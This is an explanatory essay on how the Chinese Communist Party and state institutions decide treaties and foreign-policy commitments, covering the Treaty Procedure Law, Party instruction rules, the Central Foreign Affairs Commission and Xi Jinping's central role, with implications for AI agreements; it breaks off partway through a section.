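# How the Chinese Communist Party Decides Treaties and Foreign Policy Commitments, and What This Means for AI Agreements

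## How the Party and the state share treaty-making in China

The Chinese state concludes treaties, but the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party first decide whether it will conclude the important ones. The Party has ruled the country since 1949. Its leaders hold the highest state offices, and major policy goes through Party committees before the government or the legislature acts. A foreign negotiator therefore deals with both a legal procedure set out in public statutes and a mostly secret political procedure inside the Party. This matters for agreements on trade, borders, climate and arms, and now for those on artificial intelligence (AI), since China and the United States agreed in September 2026 on a line of communication for AI-related incidents.

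The treaty articles in the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2018) cover only the legal procedure. The State Council, the central government under the premier, concludes treaties with foreign countries. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, then decides whether to ratify them, which means giving the state's final formal consent to be bound after signature. The president ratifies "pursuant to" that decision and has no discretion over it.

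Article 1 of the constitution describes the Party's leadership as "the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics". The NPC added that sentence in 2018, in an amendment that passed by 2,958 votes to two with three abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018). Nothing in the text connects Article 1 to the treaty articles, so the constitution alone doesn't specify at what stage of treaty-making the Party exercises its leadership.

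### The formal steps

The Treaty Procedure Law (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*), passed by the NPC Standing Committee in 1990, sets out the state's procedure. For a treaty in the name of the People's Republic, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, or another ministry working with it, proposes the negotiation and drafts the Chinese text. The State Council then examines the draft and decides. If the talks call for major changes, the State Council must decide again on the revised draft, so a Chinese delegation cannot make large concessions on its own authority. The premier and the foreign minister can sign by virtue of their office, but most other representatives need written authorisation.

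After an important treaty is signed, the foreign ministry submits it to the State Council, which refers it to the NPC Standing Committee. Once the committee decides in favor, the president ratifies the treaty. The ministry then exchanges the instruments of ratification with the other side or, for a multilateral treaty, deposits them with whoever keeps the original. Under Article 19, the same sequence applies, with the necessary changes, to amending or leaving a treaty. None of the law's 21 articles mentions the Communist Party.

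Outsiders can follow the last stage of treaty-making, the legislature's, through public records. In June 2025, the NPC Standing Committee had before it a proposal to ratify the convention establishing the International Organization for Mediation, according to Xinhua's *Lawmakers to review draft law revisions, proposals* (2025). The convention then appears in the list of ratified treaties annexed to the committee's yearly report, Zhao's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026). These records don't show when the Party's leaders settled the matter or what arguments came before their decision.

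### One leadership, two hierarchies

Political scientists call China a Party-state because a hierarchy of Party committees runs alongside the state hierarchy of governments, people's congresses and courts, from the capital down to the township. At each level, the Party committee outranks the government.

The strongest link between the Party and the state is that the same people hold posts in both. A Xinhua report of February 2023, reprinted in the Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2023), a study bulletin for officials, gives Xi Jinping three titles: general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission. It also lists Li Qiang and Zhao Leji as members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the group of seven at the top of the Party, a month before the NPC made Li premier and Zhao chairman of the NPC Standing Committee. The heads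 of all three treaty-making organs therefore sit together on one Party committee.

Article 65 of the constitution bars members of the NPC Standing Committee, which decides whether to ratify treaties, from holding office in the administration, which negotiates them. The ban does not cover Party office, so people in either body can also hold Party posts.

Below the top level, the Party works inside state organs through Party groups (*dangzu*). Under the CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党党组工作条例* (2019), a Party group leads the organisation in which it sits and must obey the Party body that approved its creation. The NPC Standing Committee has a Party group, which Zhao says held six collective study sessions in the year to March 2026. Party and state offices with similar work may also merge or share premises and staff, in which case the Party committee stays in charge under Article 5 of the Communist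 Party of China's *中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）*.

Throughout this structure, lower Party organisations and officials must ask a higher organisation for direction or approval on major matters. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党重大事项请示报告条例* (2019) calls this a request for instructions (*qingshi*). Major matters include those that exceed the asker's own authority and those within it that have wide effects. An important treaty would seem to qualify on either ground.

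In its *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee also commits to seeking instructions from the Party centre on major legislative matters. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, the committee's five-year legislative plans need the approval of the Party's central leadership. The 2022 Treaty Measures, State Council rules in force since January 2023, require treaties that touch vital national interests to go to the Party centre first. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, handles foreign policy more broadly.

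In practice, the "Party centre" (*dangzhongyang*) means the Politburo, its Standing Committee, and the general secretary. Official translators usually render the Chinese term as "the Party Central Committee", but the full Central Committee has about 200 voting members and meets roughly once a year, so it can hardly be the body that answers requests as they come in. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders, runs the Party between those meetings.

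The heading of the CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (2022), a regulation on consultation with China's minor parties and other groups, records that the Politburo approved the text on 27 May 2022 and the "Central Committee" issued it on 13 June. The full committee did not meet between those dates. The regulation on requests for instructions also calls Xi the "core" of the Party centre. When an official text attributes a decision to the Party centre, an outsider therefore often cannot tell whether the whole Politburo met, only its seven-member Standing Committee met, or Xi approved a document alone.

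### Three kinds of commitment

China makes far more international commitments than its legislature votes on, and a commitment's legal form is a poor indicator of its political importance.

A ratified treaty is the most formal kind. Article 7 of the Treaty Procedure Law reserves ratification for political treaties such as those of peace or friendship, treaties on territory and boundaries, treaties on judicial assistance and extradition, and any treaty that departs from existing Chinese law. It also covers treaties whose parties agree that ratification is needed, and a residual class of others. The NPC Standing Committee decided on nine ratifications in the year to March 2026, according to *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026). Most were bilateral treaties on extradition, prisoners or judicial assistance, with partners such as Serbia, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. The others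 included the United Nations agreement on biodiversity in the high seas and an amendment to the convention on mercury.

An extradition treaty with Serbia needs ratification because of its subject, even if it matters little to the Politburo. The clause covering treaties that the parties agree to ratify is more useful to a foreign government, which can ask during the talks for a text that requires ratification, and so involve the NPC Standing Committee.

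The government approves some agreements without the legislature. Under Article 8, the State Council approves them after signature, and the premier or the foreign minister signs the instrument of approval. For other agreements, Article 9 requires only that the responsible ministry file them with the State Council or, if it concluded them in its own name, register them with the foreign ministry.

This tier is probably by far the largest. China has joined more than 500 international conventions and concluded more than 20,000 bilateral treaties since 1949, according to *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (宪法室, 2024), a research opinion from the legislature's constitution office. That is an average of about 270 bilateral treaties a year. The comparison with nine ratifications relies on a single year, and the office may count as treaties some documents that the 1990 law would not. Still, the gap is wide enough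 to conclude that most of China's agreements take effect without a vote in the NPC Standing Committee.

A political commitment is a promise between governments or leaders that is not legally binding, such as a joint statement after a summit. The Treaty Procedure Law applies to treaties, agreements and other instruments "of the nature of a treaty or agreement". This implies that a purely political promise falls outside the law and has no statutory steps to follow. The Party's rules still cover it, because the duty to request instructions depends on how far-reaching a matter's effects are, whatever its legal form. Party leaders may have examined a sentence that Xi agrees to at a summit more closely than a ratified treaty on the transfer of prisoners.

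### Speed, durability and credibility

Whether Party control makes China an easier or harder partner involves three separate questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones. A hypothetical promise to warn other governments within a day of any serious AI accident can illustrate them.

*Speed* is the time between a proposal and China's consent, which in the invented case runs from another government's first draft to Beijing's agreement to it.

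*Durability* is how long China keeps the commitment as officials and circumstances change. The promise is durable if the warnings still arrive after a new foreign minister takes over, or during a crisis over Taiwan.

A commitment is *credible* if others have reason to believe in advance that China will keep it even when doing so hurts its interests. A promise to warn Washington of accidents is credible if Washington would count on a warning even when the accident happened in a military laboratory and Beijing would much rather hide it.

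Speed, durability and credibility do not always go together. Concentrating authority in a handful of leaders plausibly helps with speed, but it is also a reason to worry about durability, because those leaders can change their minds quickly. A state may also keep a promise for decades without its partners ever trusting it, so that they spend those decades taking precautions they did not need. Credibility depends on what partners can see, so a secret Party decision might bind every Chinese official who hears of it without reassuring anyone abroad.

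### What outsiders can know

Published rules are the strongest evidence of who is supposed to ask whom, but they do not show whether officials followed them in a particular case, and the Party does not publish all its rules. Some published rules are also old, including the Treaty Procedure Law, which dates from 1990. A revision of that law is not among the 130 projects in NPC Observer's translation of the legislative plan to 2028, or in the NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2026, though both plans leave room for unlisted projects. For now, the law does not mention the Party and Party regulations barely mention treaties, so anyone studying how China makes treaties has to read them together.

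Official readouts, the short accounts that state media publish after a meeting, are useful for dates, attendance and the wording of a conclusion, but almost useless for detecting disagreement. Chinese decisions typically look near-unanimous by the time they become public, as with the vote of 2,958 to two on the constitutional amendment, even though people may have argued about them earlier. A missing readout doesn't mean that no meeting took place, since the Politburo Standing Committee in particular often meets without announcing it.

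Memoirs and interviews can include details that no readout will, such as a retired negotiator's account of who resisted a concession and who overruled them. But memoirs usually appear years later and give only one participant's view, and censors have reviewed any that were published in China. Interviews are more recent, but the people willing to talk often weren't directly involved in the decision, and readers can seldom check an anonymous official's story against other sources. Both kinds of source are more informative about the foreign ministry and the trade negotiators than about the Politburo, whose members rarely talk to researchers.

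The remaining evidence is the record of what China signed, ratified, carried out or abandoned, and when. Outsiders can often verify this record without Beijing's help, so it is the best evidence of how durable China's commitments are, but it is weak evidence of why China acted as it did. If China keeps an agreement for twenty years, the reason may be Party discipline, or it may be that the agreement never required China to give up much. The nine ratifications in Zhao's report are equally consistent with a leadership that examined each treaty closely and one that approved most of them with little scrutiny.

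## The Party bodies that decide foreign policy

A foreign policy question in China usually starts in a ministry and moves up only if lower levels cannot settle it. In 2011, officials described this process to Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, who repeated their account in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission* (Sun, 2022). Ministries settled most procedural matters themselves. A Party staff office, then under the diplomat Dai Bingguo, settled much of what the ministries passed up. Dai referred matters he could not decide with certainty to Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, who took those he could not decide alone to the Politburo Standing Committee.

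That outline probably still holds, because officials must still request instructions on matters beyond their authority. The top of the hierarchy has changed more. Xi Jinping is general secretary and presides over the Standing Committee, the Politburo and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, so he takes part in a decision whichever of these bodies makes it.

### The general secretary

By convention, the general secretary is personally in charge of foreign and security policy. Under Hu, the other Standing Committee members each had their own field, but Sun points out that they were domestic generalists and none had risen through foreign policy work. Among today's members, Wang Huning, who ranks fourth and is a former professor of international politics, perhaps comes closest to having a foreign policy background.

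Reports and recommendations reach the general secretary through the staff offices of the Party's commissions and through the General Office, which manages the leaders' papers and schedules. He can decide from these papers alone or put the matter to a wider meeting.

The people who control this flow of paper may matter more than their titles suggest. Asia Society's *Foreign Affairs* (2024) identifies Lü Luhua, a career diplomat born in 1970, as the secretary who has handled Xi's daily foreign affairs work since at least 2014. Jakobson and Knox found in *New Foreign Policy Actors in China* (2010) that the heads of the General Office and the Party's Policy Research Office went on all 29 of Hu's trips abroad between 2008 and early 2010. Many of their interviewees thought this gave the two men more time with Hu than most ministers had.

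### The Standing Committee and the Politburo

*The Political Bureau of the 20th Chinese Communist Party Central Committee* (2025), a chart from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the seven members of the Standing Committee as Xi, Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. None is a serving diplomat or a general.

Jakobson and Knox presumed that the committee met every seven to ten days. Sun says it meets at least once a week, but cites a book from 2011. Both estimates therefore date from Hu's time, and neither is good evidence of how often the committee meets under Xi. The committee does not publish its agenda or deliberations.

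In most cases, the committee gives final approval to a recommendation that the relevant agencies have already worked out among themselves. In 2006, for example, China had to choose between a French and an American supplier of nuclear reactors. An expert who had helped to evaluate the bids told Jakobson and Knox that the choice was political in the end and needed Hu's approval. The American company, Westinghouse, won, partly because the US government was irritated about the trade imbalance. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the committee itself deliberates on critical questions about sovereignty, territory and sending troops.

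In a crisis, the general secretary can invite people from outside the Standing Committee to its meetings. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin, Hu's predecessor, called two expanded meetings of the committee to decide whether China should change its policy toward the United States. Representatives of ministries and Party departments took part, along with some retired senior officials. Sun considers this the best example of collective decision-making in Chinese foreign policy.

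The full Politburo had 24 members when the Party chose it in October 2022, including one career diplomat, Wang Yi. It meets less often than its Standing Committee, and state media report at least some of its sessions. For instance, at the end of January 2026 its members reviewed annual reports on Party work in the legislature, the State Council and other bodies, and discussed "other matters". According to Asia Society's *China 5*, this phrase sometimes conceals politically sensitive issues. If the Politburo discussed a pending treaty, state media could easily report it only as "other matters".

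According to Chatham House, the Politburo ranks issues in climate, aid and trade negotiations by their importance at the time and decides the highest-ranked ones fastest. The ranking can also affect who negotiates. During Donald Trump's first term, Vice-Premier Liu He oversaw the trade talks with Washington. When trade became less of a priority for both governments under Joe Biden, the work went back to a vice-minister of commerce.

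### From small group to commission

In March 1958, the Party set up a small group on foreign affairs under Chen Yi, who was vice-premier and foreign minister. Such groups, later called leading small groups, are committees of senior officials from different agencies who coordinate one field of policy. The group disappeared during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, and the Party restored it in 1981 under Li Xiannian, a member of the Standing Committee. Li held no state post at the time, as Guoguang Wu notes in a history of the group's staff, *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (Wu, 2021). Premier Li Peng led the group from 1988, and every general secretary since 1993 has led it.

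From 2000, the group had a second name, the National Security Leading Small Group, with the same members. Xi separated the two functions when he announced a National Security Commission in November 2013. In March 2018, as part of a wider overhaul of Party and state institutions, he turned the foreign affairs group into the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which also took over the work of a small group on maritime disputes.

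The commission held its first meeting on 15 May 2018, the week Liu He was in Washington for trade talks. *Strengthen CPC Central Committee Leadership over Foreign Affairs* (Xi, 2021) gives the main points of Xi's speech there in official English translation. Xi wanted the commission to perform "policy-making, deliberation and coordination", and to do more of what Chinese officials call top-level design, in which the centre sets the overall plan and everyone else works within it. Provinces and cities were to conduct their foreign dealings under the commission's leadership. He also called for closer management of the officials involved, with inspections and follow-up to ensure they carried out the Party centre's decisions in full. He said that China's sovereignty, security and development interests must never be compromised.

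Most of this is about obedience. Xi said a lot about how lower levels should carry out decisions but almost nothing about how the commission's members should reach them, and he did not mention treaties. The speech is therefore better evidence of what he thought was wrong with the old system, in which ministries and provinces acted on their own, than of how the new one works.

### Who sits on the commission in late 2026

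According to the US Congressional Research Service's *China's Diplomacy* (25 August 2026), Xi heads the commission, Premier Li Qiang is his deputy and Wang Yi directs the Commission Office.

The Party does not publish the commission's full membership, and attendance is an imperfect guide to it. Wang Huning and Han Zheng, then both on the Standing Committee, attended the first meeting, but the official report did not say whether they were members of the commission, as Han Wei noted in *New Foreign Affairs Commission Sets Tone for China's Diplomacy*, written for the Chinese news outlet Caixin.

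From the few official readouts, Asia Society reconstructs the usual membership:

- the general secretary, the premier and the vice president;
- the heads of the Party's International Liaison Department, which deals with foreign political parties, and of its Propaganda Department, along with the director of the State Council Information Office;
- the ministers of foreign affairs, national defence, public security, state security and commerce;
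- the heads of the agencies for Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and overseas Chinese.

The list of names in Sun's testimony closely matches this one, although most of the people on it have since changed jobs. Neither list includes a minister for science or industry. Other Party commissions oversee those fields.

Outsiders don't know how often the commission meets, because state media rarely report its sessions. Besides diplomacy, it covers foreign trade, propaganda abroad, overseas intelligence and counterespionage. According to Asia Society, the commission makes decisions, assigns responsibilities and checks whether agencies have followed its instructions.

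### Why the Office director outranks the foreign minister

The commission's members all have other jobs, so the Commission Office does the daily work. Its staff research foreign policy questions, draft and oversee rules on foreign affairs, answer queries from ministries and provinces, and follow up with the bureaucracy on the commission's decisions. They also consult the agencies involved and combine their views into a recommendation for the top leader. According to Sun, the director can settle less important, procedural and operational issues without referring them to a higher level.

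In the 1980s, according to Wu, the Office's forerunner was a small advisory unit in the State Council, and its director ranked no higher than a deputy foreign minister. Its role began to grow after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, because Chinese leaders wanted secret contacts with the White House and a little-known office suited that better than a foreign ministry with a public role. Liu Huaqiu, the diplomat who handled the contacts, became its director in 1994. Jiang moved the Office from the State Council to the Party in 1998, with Liu holding the rank of full minister.

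Hu built it up for a different reason. In Wu's account, Jiang kept so much influence after retiring that Hu struggled to control the foreign ministry, so Hu worked through Dai Bingguo, whom Jiang's circle had sidelined. Dai became director in 2005 and later a state councillor, a rank above an ordinary minister, so the director outranked the foreign minister for the first time. Dai's successor, Yang Jiechi, rose further, joining the Politburo in 2017.

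The director's seniority therefore comes from personal rank in the Party. *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges* (Cunningham 2025) points out that the Office still has only the standing of a ministry and that no rule gives its director a Politburo seat, although every director since 2018 has had one. In the 1990s, by contrast, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sat on the Politburo, while the head of the Office's forerunner was a deputy minister. To judge how senior a Chinese official is, a foreign government should look at Party rank before job title.

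Wang Yi has been both foreign minister and head of the Commission Office since July 2023. He first served as foreign minister from 2013 to 2022, joined the Politburo in October 2022 and took over the Commission Office in January 2023. His successor as minister, Qin Gang, last appeared in public on 25 June 2023 and lost the job a month later, and Wang replaced him. Wang is the first person to hold both posts while on the Politburo.

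State media still use both of Wang's titles. When he met American participants in a political dialogue on 13 November 2026, People's Daily Online's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) described him as a Politburo member and director of the Office. Three weeks later, when he received the deputy prime minister of Luxembourg, CGTN's *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026) called him the foreign minister.

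Under Yang, foreign ministry proposals went to a more senior official outside the ministry, who could weigh them against what the commerce or security ministries wanted before they reached Xi. Now the foreign minister also runs the Office that screens his ministry's proposals. This should save time, and foreign counterparts who talk to the minister now have a contact with direct access to the top leadership. But other ministries have lost a neutral arbiter, and Xi has lost one independent check on what the diplomats tell him. These effects are inferences from the organisation chart, since no insider has described how the Office has worked since 2023.

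Wang doesn't fully control his own ministry, either. Another official leads the ministry's Party committee, which oversees the staff who are Party members. Xi gave that job in 2019 to Qi Yu, who came from the Party's personnel department and had no diplomatic experience.

### The military and the security commission

The armed forces report to Xi separately, through the Central Military Commission, which he also chairs. The commission commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Party and takes no orders from the premier. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the commission's offices has run China's military diplomacy since 2016, with the Ministry of National Defence as its public face. The defence minister probably sits on the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, but he does not command the forces that an arms agreement would restrict.

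Accounts differ on how far the foreign policy bodies can direct the military. Wu writes that the Commission Office takes command of the PLA's foreign conduct, but he infers this from the principle that the Party commands the army and gives no example of the Office overruling a general. An article in War on the Rocks says, more cautiously, that the Central Foreign Affairs Commission integrates input from the Central Military Commission, the foreign ministry and the State Council. This seems closer to the truth, because Wang Yi has no authority over the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If diplomats and officers disagree about whether to accept a limit on a weapon, Xi is the only person who can clearly give orders to both.

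Officials from both hierarchies take part in negotiations. Foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. PLA officers from the armaments and general staff departments also attended, but the delegation list described them as defence ministry officials, a Chinese non-proliferation official told Jakobson and Knox.

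Xi has since removed most of the officers at the top of this hierarchy. On 24 January 2026, state media announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the first-ranked vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists three earlier removals, starting with Li Shangfu in October 2023. These were five of the six officers who joined the commission with Xi in 2022. Even before the January announcement, China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese elite politics, suggested that Xi may have removed more members of the commission than Mao Zedong did in 27 years.

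The National Security Commission also handles some foreign policy issues. Xi chairs it, and Li Qiang, Zhao Leji and Cai Qi are his deputies. Sun considers it senior to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission because, by her count, it has ten Politburo members to the other's two, leaving aside Xi and the premier. When both handle an issue, such as North Korea's nuclear weapons, she expects the security commission to prevail, and she thinks that viewing diplomacy in terms of security leaves little room for compromise.

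Her tally compares a 2017 list with one from 2018 or later, and she infers from rank that the security side prevails, without documenting a dispute that it won. The Asia Society sees more a division of labour, in which the security commission leads on crises and the foreign affairs commission leads on overall strategy. On either view, an agreement about dangerous technology could come before both commissions.

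### Does the commission decide?

Scholars disagree about whether the Central Foreign Affairs Commission makes decisions or prepares them for someone else. Wu calls the commission and its Office the decision-making centre of Chinese foreign affairs. Several people whom Jakobson and Knox interviewed in 2009 and 2010 presumed that the small group that preceded the commission made all but the most critical decisions, and that the Standing Committee, whose members mostly lacked detailed knowledge, merely gave formal approval. Not everyone agreed, and only 19 of the 71 interviews were with Party officials, government representatives or PLA officers.

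Sun thinks the commission has less power than its promotion from "leading small group" suggests. She argues that the old name implied that its members led collectively, whereas a "commission" is a place for consultation, coordination and implementation, and Xi makes the key decisions himself. Her argument from the name is weak, because Xi put policy-making first among the commission's tasks in 2018, and the Law on Foreign Relations of 2023 gives it the same role. But she could still be right that Xi makes the key decisions, since a body with the formal power to decide can approve whatever its chairman wants.

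Chatham House argued in 2021 that more of the influence lies below the Party's leaders. The leaders have neither the time nor the expertise to judge every foreign policy issue quickly, and when they and the commission meet, they almost never get through the whole agenda. Ministries fill the gap. Four of them share the lead on the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and 15 other institutions contribute to the final decisions on projects. According to Chatham House, policy often comes from bargaining among these agencies and the provinces, without a master plan.

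Some of this disagreement is about what counts as deciding. If an office prepares a recommendation so thoroughly that its superiors only sign it, one scholar will say that the office decided and another that it coordinated. The scholars are also considering different issues. Ministries can bargain over which railway to finance in Africa, but they have much less room to bargain over Taiwan.

There is also little evidence that could settle the rest. A clear test would be a case in which the commission recommended one course and the Standing Committee chose another, but neither Wu nor Sun describes one. Such a case would be odd under Xi, because he presides over both bodies and would have to change his mind or be overruled between the two meetings. Most plausibly, the Office and the commission settle ordinary policy and prepare the large questions for Xi, who decides them whether or not the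 Standing Committee then approves. If so, a foreign negotiator learns much more from hearing that Xi has approved a text than from hearing that "the commission" supports it.

### From bargaining to one decision-maker

As general secretary, Hu was first among equals. He had the most influence over foreign policy, and any major decision needed his support, but other members of the Standing Committee could dissent, and a few times before 2012 they prevailed. Sun mentions Zhou Yongkang, whose backing helped a state oil company invest in an unstable Sudan. Agencies and companies understood that individual members had this influence. Jakobson and Knox found that because leaders decided by consensus, a lobby could affect policy by winning over a single member of the committee.

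The system also made it hard to get anyone to take responsibility. A foreign ministry official told Jakobson and Knox that after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Hu had to edit the wording of China's reaction himself because nobody else wanted to answer for it.

Foreign leaders saw this problem at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009. Chinese diplomats were inclined to compromise so that other countries would not blame China for wrecking the agreement, but officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, refused to accept fixed targets. When Premier Wen Jiabao sided with the diplomats in a crucial meeting with other governments, the agency's senior representative opposed him, and no compromise followed. Jakobson and Knox heard this account from one Chinese official who took part, so it may reflect only one side of the dispute. Even so, it is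 hard to imagine an agency official opposing Xi in such a meeting.

Xi ended this way of working without changing the formal rules. The Party still professes democratic centralism, the principle that members debate and vote before a decision and obey it afterwards. In practice, Sun says, "decision by one authority" has replaced it. In a 2021 newspaper article, Yang Jiechi, then director of the Commission Office, credited China's diplomatic achievements to Xi's personal command. Officials had to say such things in public, so Yang might have written this even if Xi had delegated a great deal. Appointments and dismissals are better evidence of Xi's control. He made Qin Gang foreign minister ahead of more senior diplomats, and Qin lost the post within seven months.

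Agencies below the top leadership still compete and bargain over money and responsibilities, especially when Xi endorses a goal in vague terms and leaves the details open. They can no longer count on a patron in the Standing Committee to contradict him, so they probably argue more about what he meant than about whether he was right.

### What information reaches Xi

A leader who decides alone depends heavily on the reports he gets. In the foreign ministry, these begin as cables from embassies, which staff in the relevant division turn into a report. The report then goes through a deputy director, a department director and a vice-minister to the minister, and each of them can demand revisions. Important reports continue to the Party's General Office. Sun mentions an extreme case in which 99 officials handled one report. Research institutes also send up papers, either on their own initiative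 or at the request of the Commission Office or the General Office. Most of the influential institutes belong to a ministry or to the government, so they are not fully independent sources.

*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) distinguishes three types of system for getting information to a leader. In an *integrated* system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can all get information to the leader, and they also hear and challenge each other's claims, which improves what they report. A *fragmented* system lacks good channels to the leader. In a *siloed* system, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others report. Miscalculation in a crisis is more likely in fragmented and siloed systems.

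In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost argues that leaders may deliberately choose institutions that inform them poorly in order to protect themselves politically, since a well-informed and well-connected bureaucracy can also punish the leader it serves. During the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, Chinese diplomats privately doubted the severity of the Soviet threat and thought that alternatives to conflict might serve Mao better, but the institutions Mao had built kept those doubts from reaching him. The same problem occurs in democracies. *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview with Jost, describes how Deng Xiaoping cut himself off from his own experts in the 1979 war with Vietnam, as Lyndon Johnson had in the American war there a decade earlier.

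On paper, Xi has moved China toward an integrated system. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission puts diplomats, the defence minister, two security ministries and the commerce minister on one committee, with a staff to combine their reports. If its members argued freely, Xi might be better informed than Hu was, who often heard from whichever agency had found a patron.

There is reason to doubt that they do. Sun describes a bandwagon effect in which officials and scholars who disagree with Xi's foreign policy lose resources and influence, while those who want promotion compete to match his taste for assertiveness. Researchers who used to speak fairly freely with foreigners now need permission even to meet them online, so they have less to report. The military's separate line to Xi is also what Jost would call a silo, unless the security commission or some other forum opens it to challenge.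 Since January 2026, the military has had very few experienced commanders at the top.

These are reasons to expect that Xi gets poor information, but they don't show that he does. Jost's historical cases rest on evidence that emerged decades later, and outsiders have no comparable records for the present leadership. His theory also assumes that the bureaucracy knows something useful that the leader does not. If an embassy has already adjusted its cables to what Beijing wants to read, a better committee at the top will only pass on the same mistake. For a foreign government, the danger is that Xi approves an agreement without having heard from the officials who would have to carry it out how it would burden them.

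## How Party approval enters the making of a treaty

A Chinese ministry needs the Party centre's approval to conclude an important treaty. The only published state rule that applies this requirement specifically to treaties is in the Treaty Measures, a State Council decree that Premier Li Keqiang signed in autumn 2022. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), a treaty should be reported to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it if it involves "vital national interests" in fields including politics, diplomacy, the economy, society and security.

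Those fields cover most of what a government does, so much depends on which interests count as vital. The official summary does not define them, so ministry officials probably make the first judgement.

The timing of the report is also unclear. In the NPC Standing Committee's Treaty Procedure Law, "conclusion" covers every step from proposing negotiations to exchanging ratification instruments. A duty to report before conclusion could therefore apply before talks open, before signature or only before ratification.

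A treaty that affects vital interests needs a decision from the Party centre, even if, on a narrow reading, the state Measures require a ministry only to inform the Party centre. The Party's 2019 regulation distinguishes a report (*baogao*), which only gives a higher body information, from a request for instructions. Article 12 of the regulation lists diplomacy, national security and defence among the matters that the Party centre itself manages, and lower bodies must both report on these and request instructions. Under Article 19, they must ask before they act, early enough for the higher body to study the question.

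The Measures probably wrote down what ministries were already doing. The official statement describes them as drawing on previous practice, and the Party regulation had been in force since January 2019. The duty to report to the Party centre now also appeared in a state regulation, where foreign lawyers could find it but could also easily miss it. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), an English-language summary, lists deadlines, local governments, Hong Kong and Macao among the notable provisions, but not this duty.

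### State law and Party rules

Six texts matter most here. Three belong to state law and three are internal rules of the Party.

| Rule | Kind | Full text public? | Bearing on treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty Procedure Law (1990) | State law | Yes | Sets the state's steps without mentioning the Party |
| 2022 Treaty Measures | State regulation, below a law in rank | Yes | Require a report to the Party centre on treaties that involve vital national interests |
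| Foreign Relations Law (2023) | State law | Yes | Puts all foreign relations under Party leadership |
| Regulation on requests for instructions (2019) | Party rule | Yes | Requires lower bodies to take major diplomatic matters to the Party centre |
| Regulations on Party leadership of foreign affairs (Politburo review, November 2023) | Party rule | Apparently not | Unknown |
| Regulation on the Party's central coordinating bodies (Politburo review, June 2025) | Party rule | Apparently not | Probably indirect, through the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

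Party rules bind Party organisations and members, who face Party discipline if they break them. Almost all senior Chinese officials are Party members, so the rules cover nearly everyone who would negotiate or sign a treaty. Article 44 of the 2019 regulation lists punishable conduct, beginning with officials who make their own decision on a major matter that belongs to the Party centre. It also covers officials who push problems upward to avoid responsibility, so asking about everything isn't safe either. But taking a decision that belongs to the centre is a breach of political discipline, while excessive caution is not, so an official who doubts whether a treaty is important enough to refer to the centre would be wise to ask.

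*The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), adopted by the NPC Standing Committee, is much more general. Article 5 puts China's conduct of foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". In the Chinese text, the phrase is *jizhong tongyi lingdao*, literally "centralised and unified leadership". Article 44 of the Party regulation uses the same phrase for what an official damages by usurping a decision.

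Article 9 makes a "central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for policy-making, deliberation and coordination. The law doesn't name the body, but the description matches Xi's 2018 instructions to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The chapter on functions and powers lists this Party body first, before the legislature, the president and the State Council.

Articles 5 and 9 give the Party's role a basis in state law, but neither requires anyone to submit a treaty to anyone, so they create no step that an official could be accused of skipping. Article 10 covers the legislature's power to ratify treaties, and Article 12 covers the State Council's power to conclude them. The 2022 Treaty Measures and the 2019 Party regulation are more useful to a foreign government trying to work out when Beijing can agree to a treaty.

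On 27 November 2023, the Politburo reviewed regulations on the Party's leadership of foreign affairs work (*中国共产党领导外事工作条例*), the Party rules that deal most directly with diplomacy. State media reported the review but did not print the text, and it does not seem to have become public since, so foreign governments apparently cannot read it. The regulations may well define which treaties go to the Party centre and at what stage.

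The same is true of the regulation on the Party's central coordinating bodies (*党中央决策议事协调机构工作条例*), which the Politburo reviewed on 30 June 2025. It covers how the Party sets up and runs these bodies, which include the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. According to the official readout, they should concentrate on major matters and coordinate other agencies without doing those agencies' work. If the commission follows this, it should leave treaty drafting to the ministries.

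### From proposal to signature

A treaty begins with a proposal from a ministry. Under Article 4 of the Treaty Procedure Law, China can conclude an agreement in the name of the People's Republic, its government or a single government department, and the choice affects who must consent. A department can decide alone on an agreement in its own name and within its own field. If the agreement raises a major issue or touches another department's work, the State Council decides.

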